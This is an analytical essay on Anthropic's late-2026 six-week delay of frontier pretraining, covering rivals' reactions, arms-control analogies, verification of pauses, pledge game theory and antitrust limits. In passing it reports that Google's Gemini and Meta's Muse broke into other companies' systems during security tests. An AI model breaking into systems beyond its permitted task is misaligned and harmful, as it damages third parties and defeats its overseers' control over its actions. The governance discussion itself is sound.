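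Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require other companies to match it. Outside evaluators are a means of verification and do not by themselves slow a laboratory down. Anthropic had said in June that it would expect to slow down only if its rivals verifiably did so too.

Altman quickly replied, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also pledged that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he acknowledged the shift towards safety would have downsides, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

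The pledge on evaluators looks more like reciprocation than any other response in 2026, because it copied a specific measure within days of a rival adopting it. Altman's general support for pacing is weaker evidence, because Bloomberg had reported his interest in a coordinated pause the day before Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI also had its own reasons to accept scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had already investigated.

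By the end of November Anthropic had begun to carry out its commitment. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported that the company had brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. At Anthropic's invitation, METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself. This alarming result suggests that Anthropic may not have sought outside review only for publicity.

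The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, described the commitment "from Anthropic, and then from OpenAI" as excellent, but wrote that neither company was giving evaluators an employee's full access. He attributed this mostly to intellectual property, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets, and guarding them from people who move freely around the building is expensive and annoying. OpenAI's leaders did not mention embedded evaluators in their 30 November statement on safety standards.

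### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible American law on frontier AI and described Anthropic's voluntary measures in the same spirit. The main news was that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

The summer's halts had followed failures, but Amodei said that this one was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

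The essay covered several other restrictions, and some news reports conflated them. Johnson, for example, described the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the release pause was a separate measure that affected different models.

| Activity | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next frontier model | Start moved from November to January, or later if safety work falls short |
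| General release of some new frontier models | Paused until the systems that detect misuse reach a higher standard |
| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | Delayed during further testing and work on monitoring |
| Use of newly trained models to help build their successors | A 14-day wait, on an experimental basis |
| Smaller-scale internal research and development | Continues |
| Safety and security research | Continues, with more staff |
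| Claude models already on sale | Remain available |

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. It applies after Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, though staff can use the model for safety work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* compares it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require before a much more capable model helps to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long, but it would apply more often if the law covered only large advances.

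Anthropic also described how it would use the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Many of the first group came from the teams that train models and run them efficiently. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also replacing outside software with its own and improving its training data.

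Some of this work would have been worth doing for commercial reasons. Stolen weights would give a competitor the product as well as endanger the public, and Anthropic also planned to protect its algorithmic secrets. Moving staff is probably a better sign of sacrifice, because engineers who leave pretraining for monitoring stop making the next model more capable.

### How much six weeks cost

Amodei called the delay substantial for this industry. He wrote that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. METR's estimate makes the delay more significant, since a company improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier loses about as much progress in six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks then.

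But these calculations assume that the next model will arrive six weeks late. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and their results may make the training run more efficient. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how firm the November date was. A large training run can be late because the machines or the data are not ready. Unless the evaluators inside Anthropic confirm the original schedule, the public must rely on the company's account of it.

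Investors did not seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The company had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, raising a record $81 billion. One day's trading proves little, since other news may have moved the price, and shareholders may have thought that better security would protect their investment. But the rise suggests that they did not expect the delay to seriously damage the company.

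The release pause may have cost more in the short term. Amodei referred to "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", and revenue lost this way does not depend on an unpublished schedule. But this pause was also partial. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* pointed out that Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most capable lines.

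### What Anthropic asked of its rivals

Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic wanted other developers to do the same. Amodei's request was less direct. He presented the delay and the other measures as first steps towards following the law he was proposing, and as evidence that Anthropic believed in its principles. Legislators were therefore at least as important an audience as rival laboratories.

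Amodei explained how he expected an example to spread. Anthropic has long described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. According to Amodei, many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. He admitted that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

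The account is plausible for practices that help a company hire and are easy to copy. Amodei did not give an example of a rival that had postponed a major training run for this reason. Thezvi argues that a company trying to lead the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, draws others into that race as well as into competing on safety. He considers Anthropic's present standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the exchange is worthwhile.

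Amodei continued to reject a full pause in AI development, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He feared that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, valued the technology's benefits and believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Thezvi complained that Amodei had not addressed the important question of whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

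In his proposed law, Amodei considered two ways of slowing development. One would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research. The other would block the training or deployment of a model above a given capability level until its safeguards had improved to match. He was more enthusiastic about the second because it would reward companies for making their models safer. A federal body could decide when such a pause was necessary, so individual companies would not have to.

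### OpenAI's statement on the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a much shorter company statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI could become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human capabilities grew. They also proposed that no developer should pass certain capability thresholds without demonstrating adequate safeguards.

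In the statement, Altman and Brockman cited the pause that OpenAI had begun in September, "at a real competitive cost", and used it to argue that the industry needed common standards. They wrote that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. They did not announce a new pause or mention Anthropic's.

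That commitment is hard to test because any developer can say that its approach preserves human control. The proposal on thresholds is more concrete. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people could still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress in perplexity over time, although competitors might learn from it.

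Publishing those figures was a unilateral step, but it gave rivals information without slowing OpenAI down. The figures also have weaknesses as a common measure. Webtekno reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from models reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI measured its results on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

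Much of the statement was already in preparation, although its timing makes it look like an answer to Amodei. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it built on a 22 November essay in which Pachocki called on developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold. In an accompanying post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the limits on superintelligence as "a high-level idea".

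The two companies also differed over enforcement. Amodei wanted regulators to have the power to stop training or deployment. Altman and Brockman proposed no means of enforcing their limits and did not discuss government intervention. However, Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

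### Google, Meta, xAI and China

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Altman, as supporters of Amodei's September essay. The essay made a general proposal that mostly required action by governments or by the industry together, so supporting it did not commit Musk or Hassabis to stopping anything.

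On 18 September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a security test in May. The incident was much like those that led OpenAI and Anthropic to halt some of their work. Google nonetheless announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

Meta's Muse model had also broken into another company's systems during a test, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. On his account, each company could decide for itself when to hold a model back, so Meta would have no reason to match another company's pause.

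Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI did agree to one common measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it as a step toward embedded evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a hoax within three days of the September essay.

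Alberto records reactions from the Chinese state and its newspapers, but none from Chinese laboratories. Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This claim had some basis, because Amodei wanted coordination with Beijing but also tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China and stronger measures against the copying of American models. A Chinese developer could accept all his safety arguments and still refuse an arrangement intended to keep it behind. The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents in September.

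*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) described the new schedule on 3 December 2026, three days after the announcement. No other laboratory was then known to have postponed a training run in response, though a rival that wanted to respond might have needed more time to rearrange its plans.

### The charge of self-interest

One of the two commercial explanations that critics have offered for Anthropic's restraint is publicity. Alberto reports that some readers took the September essay for "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", which Anthropic completed in November. He chose to take Amodei at his word, because he thought the essay's argument had weaknesses even if Amodei was sincere. The suspicion fits the timing of the essay better than that of the delay, which Anthropic announced after the IPO. But a listed company still has reasons to want good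 publicity.

The other explanation is that Anthropic wants rules that would favour it. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Anthropic could afford audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small competitor could. A legal limit on the pace of progress could also protect whichever companies were ahead when it took effect.

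Amodei had anticipated the charge. He wrote in September that Anthropic had long called for well-considered regulation, even when this drew accusations of hype or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, though such claims are difficult for outsiders to check.

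The details of his proposed law are a better answer. Companies that want convenient regulation often ask for a single national law that overrides stricter local ones, and for protection from lawsuits if they comply. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei opposed both, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that compliance should not shield a company from liability for harm. These terms would expose Anthropic to more regulation and more lawsuits than the kind of law its critics suspect it of wanting, but they would not remove its advantage over smaller companies in meeting the cost.

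## Whether a single laboratory's pause could induce rivals to follow

The first few days after Anthropic announced its delay are too short a period to show whether rivals will follow, but earlier unilateral steps offer some guidance on what might happen over a longer one. Bidgood and Revill compared three of them: Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing, the exchange of arms cuts in 1991, and Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons.

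They advise a state that wants reciprocation to act when its rival is at a similar stage of military modernisation, choose a step that requires sacrifice and is hard to reverse, and build on arms control that has already worked. To build trust, they recommend giving private notice before any public announcement. If the state hopes for a formal agreement later, it should also define the scope of its step clearly and let others see that it has carried the step out, whether or not anyone reciprocates.

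Bidgood and Revill offer these as hypotheses, because three American and Soviet cases cannot prove them. The conditions also tended to occur together. In 1991 the two countries were on good terms, both had nearly finished modernising, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev first, so nobody can say which mattered most.

The biological weapons case counts against one item on the list, private notice. Nixon apparently gave Moscow none, yet by August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that the Soviet Union might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. The two countries signed one in 1972. The United States had meanwhile begun destroying its stocks and had invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. A senior Russian scholar later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the proof. The Soviet Union went on to build a large secret biological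 weapons programme in breach of the treaty. When an activity is easy to hide, a rival may promise to stop but continue in secret.

### The conditions applied to a company

Bidgood and Revill suspect that unilateral steps work best when weapons development has levelled off. AI development has not levelled off at any frontier laboratory, so a pause would always interrupt ongoing work. Each company also has its own short development cycle. A six-week pause with a common start date would therefore hurt a company that has reserved thousands of chips for a run the following Monday much more than one that has just released a model.

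A company could instead delay its next step by a set amount. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a proposal posted online, suggests that each company leave a minimum gap between its frontier model releases. The delay would start at two weeks and grow by perhaps two weeks after each release, up to a maximum of 12 or 24 weeks. If one company defected, the others could shorten their gaps. The small, growing steps resemble GRIT, although the companies would agree on them first.

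A company that pauses training cannot recover the lost weeks, but it can resume whenever it chooses. It could make the pause harder to reverse by giving up leased computing capacity, though this would leave less for safety research. It could also sign a contract that lets outside evaluators decide when training resumes. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators report on the company, but the company still makes that decision.

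Anthropic made the scope of its restrictions reasonably clear, although some reporters still confused one with another. OpenAI's September pause was open-ended, so a competitor that wanted to match it would have had to guess how long to pause.

### How a laboratory differs from a state

A superpower that stopped testing still had its nuclear deterrent, which in Osgood's view made it safe to take small risks. A laboratory that pauses has no equivalent, because its best model loses much of its commercial value once a competitor releases a better one, which may happen within a few months.

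Gorbachev waited nearly 19 months for the United States to reciprocate. Amodei puts the gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, so a laboratory that waited as long would probably fall well behind several of them. A company therefore loses far more than a state by persisting as GRIT requires, unless it limits its restraint to an activity it can do without.

Customers and investors add to the pressure on a laboratory that pauses. The Soviet Union could stop testing without losing customers to the United States, but a business that uses Claude can often switch to a competing model, and shareholders can sell within seconds. Researchers who want to work on the most capable systems can also leave. Anthropic's share price rose when it announced its six-week delay, but investors had little reason to expect a long halt.

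A laboratory also faces several rivals. During the Cold War, each superpower mainly watched the other, although French and Chinese tests complicated matters. OpenAI has to consider Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers as well as Anthropic, and it could not infer the others' plans from a pause by Anthropic.

A company is better placed in one respect than the United States or the Soviet Union was, because a government can turn one firm's practice into a legal duty for all, including competitors who were never persuaded. No authority stood above the two states. Something like this has already happened with safety policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable documents within the next eight months, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish one. However, the companies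 had other reasons to write such policies, and publishing a document is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

Amodei has tried this route. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory testing for several kinds of risk.

Governments can also halt one company without halting its rivals. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it pointed out that people could already reproduce the flaw at issue in rival systems.

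### Checking a training pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A training run causes no tremor, releases no debris, and can use the same chips that answer customers' questions. How much an outsider can check depends on what a company says it has stopped.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they cannot |
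|---|---|---|
| "We have postponed a release" | Whether the model is on sale | Whether staff are using it inside the company |
| "We are using less computing power" | The approximate size of large data centres, from satellite images, building permits and power supplies | What the chips are doing, and how much capacity the company rents elsewhere |
| "We have postponed pretraining" | Very little without access to the company | The original schedule, and whether a run is under way |
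| "We have slowed our research" | Some staff moves and publications | Better algorithms, which may need only small experiments |

The proposal for gradual slowdowns relies on release dates because they are the easiest to verify. But a company that delays only its releases may still use the new models to build better ones, so delaying releases does less than other forms of restraint to address the danger that worries Amodei most.

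Regulators know somewhat more than the public. European law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass a set computing threshold. This requirement could help reveal a new training run at a company that obeyed the law, but it was not designed to confirm that a company had stopped training.

Evaluators inside a company have a better chance of detecting a secret run, because they can read its schedules and records of chip use. The run would also be hard to hide from the company's own engineers, some of whom might report it. These checks are weakest for the laboratories under the most suspicion, since Anthropic's evaluators cannot see inside a Chinese laboratory or an American one that refuses them entry.

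Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think governments could solve much of this problem by controlling hardware. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. A coalition including the United States and China could track new chips, gather them into registered clusters and inspect how their owners used them. The researchers concede that better algorithms might gradually reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. No laboratory could set up such a system alone, and nobody has built one.

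### Three rivals instead of one

The two-party threshold model leaves out a difficulty that arises even when everyone trusts the initiator. Suppose one laboratory has paused, and its three rivals, A, B and C, are certain it is sincere. A and B each gain 2 by pausing if C pauses too, and lose 6 if C carries on. C gains 2 by pausing if both A and B do, and loses 6 if either carries on. All three would prefer a joint pause to a race.

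If A thinks there is an even chance that C will pause, its expected gain from pausing is

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2

and it keeps training. B makes the same calculation. C expects both of them to carry on, so it carries on too. The lone step fails although the initiator has removed every doubt about its own motives. A longer or more expensive pause would not help, because A and B are worried about C.

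Now suppose the initiator keeps training but pledges to pause on 1 March if A, B and C have all made the same pledge by then. If C refuses, A loses nothing by signing, because nobody pauses. If everyone signs, A gains 2. The same is true of B and C, so each has a reason to sign, whatever it expects the others to do. Unlike the lone pause, the conditional pledge works because no company has to stop before it knows that the rest will.

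This assumes that the companies keep their word. C depends on three others: the initiator, A and B. If C gives each a 90% chance of complying and treats them as independent, the chance that all three comply is 0.9³, or about 0.73. That is just below the threshold of 6/8, or 0.75, so C refuses, although it would have accepted a pause that depended on only one of them. At 95% each, the combined chance is about 0.86 and C signs. Faster detection would also help. If inspectors could catch a secret run soon enough to cut C's loss from 6 to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and C would sign even at 90%.

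A pledge of this kind cannot persuade a company that would rather race whatever the others do. If C is such a company, nobody pauses, much as a single state can keep the test ban treaty from taking effect. The initiator could stop requiring C to pause, but in this example A and B would then refuse. The initiator at least loses nothing by making the pledge, whereas it would have lost its lead by pausing alone.

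A company gives up nothing by making a conditional pledge, though, so the pledge is also weak evidence of good intentions. A company that expected C to refuse could sign purely for the publicity. Vague terms make this easier. Anthropic did not name the developers "at or near the frontier" that would also have to slow down under its conditional pledge of June, or say how long a pause would last, although it acknowledged in the same paper that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

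A laboratory could combine the two approaches by pausing briefly on its own and offering to extend the pause if named competitors joined. The brief pause would give some evidence that the laboratory was sincere, and the condition would limit its losses if none did. Anthropic's November delay was a brief unilateral pause of this kind, but the company tied any extension to its own progress on safety rather than to its rivals' actions.

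### What competition law allows

The more precisely companies write their pledges, the more those pledges look like an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or sell products.

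Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the gentler test. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that competition on price would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the purpose of the law. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decline to.

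Felstead illustrates the problem with a scheme devised by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it, and others would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the legal risk is small. It is larger if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who can trigger pauses, and largest if they all sign a formal agreement. A plaintiff trying to prove that an agreement existed would use as evidence the same commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make companies comply.

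If one company pauses on its own and a rival notices and independently decides to do the same, the two have not made an agreement, and American courts do not treat parallel behaviour by itself as proof of a conspiracy. GRIT fits antitrust law rather well in this respect, because one side moves and the other answers in its own way. Bidgood and Revill's advice to talk privately first is harder to reconcile with that law. Private contacts helped Kennedy in 1963 and Bush in 1991, but if two chief executives talked privately shortly before both halted training, a judge could see those talks as evidence of an agreement.

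A public invitation also carries legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for inviting a competitor to collude even if the competitor never accepts. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war. The case concerned prices and ended in a settlement, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat an appeal about safety. A general call for caution is probably much safer than an offer that names competitors, dates and terms, but the specific offer is most likely to work in the three-rival example.

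Subscribers have already sued over the September exchange, claiming that Amodei's essay and the same-day public replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis amounted to an unlawful agreement to slow down (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. The claim looks weak because the replies contained few commitments, but it gives executives a reason to be careful. A plaintiff could use the best evidence of reciprocity, a prompt and explicit answer to a rival's restraint, as evidence of collusion.

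The risk extends beyond the United States. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. The case shows that regulators can punish competitors for agreeing to limit technical progress, even without price fixing. It differs from a pause by AI laboratories in that the carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, rather than one that might cause it.

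Companies can jointly ask for a law without breaking antitrust rules, but they risk breaking them if they agree to stop work until the law passes. In 1983, lawyers in Washington refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1990. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites that case in discussing a collective slowdown, and adds that a federal statute protecting joint research would give the laboratories only partial protection.

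Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for certain safety conversations, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

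Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they are discussing different things. Existing law probably allows companies to exchange information about a security flaw, but promising each other to delay their next models could violate antitrust law. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a statute soon.

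### The case for stopping alone

Some commentators on AI safety want Anthropic to pause alone, because a company can adopt that form of restraint faster and with less legal risk than any other. They propose something much more drastic than a six-week delay to one stage of training. Anthropic would stop all work on more capable models for perhaps three months, move everyone it could to safety research, let outsiders verify that it had done so, and ask its competitors to do the same.

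Advocates of a pause argue that it would test whether other laboratories meant what they have said about slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's suggestion that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development", and Hassabis has said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society. These remarks commit nobody to anything while every company continues. If a leading company stopped, its competitors would have to follow or explain publicly why they would not. Advocates also expect a company's willingness to lose billions of dollars to alarm voters and legislators more than any essay could. And if the alignment problem is as hard as they fear, a safety-minded company's lead offers little protection, because that company could not control the resulting system either.

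Anthropic itself makes the main argument against expecting rivals to follow. It wrote in June that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. MIRI's researchers want development to stop far more than Anthropic does, but they also think a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, because the second-placed country would catch up and carry on. They favour an international agreement. A June report by OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

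The objection that a pause would give the lead to the least careful developer is strong against an indefinite pause but fairly weak against a short one. It also depends on who is next in line. Anthropic's closest American competitors include OpenAI and Google, which have safety teams and published safety policies. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, as Amodei believes, a three-month pause would not let them overtake. If they are only three months behind, the low end of the range in the proposal for gradual slowdowns, they would catch up.

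Advocates have less evidence that competitors would follow. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop its largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed the letter and no laboratory stopped. The request came from outside the industry, so it does not show how companies would react to a competitor that had already paused and accepted the losses. A bigger problem is that a company that says it would slow down if the others did has not promised to follow just one of them. If Anthropic stopped, such a company could continue training without breaking its promise, because Google or a Chinese laboratory had not stopped.

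A pause might do more to influence politics, but the evidence for this is also mixed. The Hugging Face attack prompted Altman to talk about pacing, but he was reacting to a failure rather than to a competitor's restraint. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislators that slow probably wouldn't pass a law during a three-month pause, though they might remember the pause when they later wrote one.

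A company that stopped would also need to explain what danger had made it stop. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its November delay, so its competitors had no new danger to consider. If a laboratory published convincing evidence that its safety methods had failed, and that others used the same methods, competitors might stop to protect themselves. They would be responding to the evidence rather than the pause, but the pause could make the warning more believable because the company had acted on it at its own expense.
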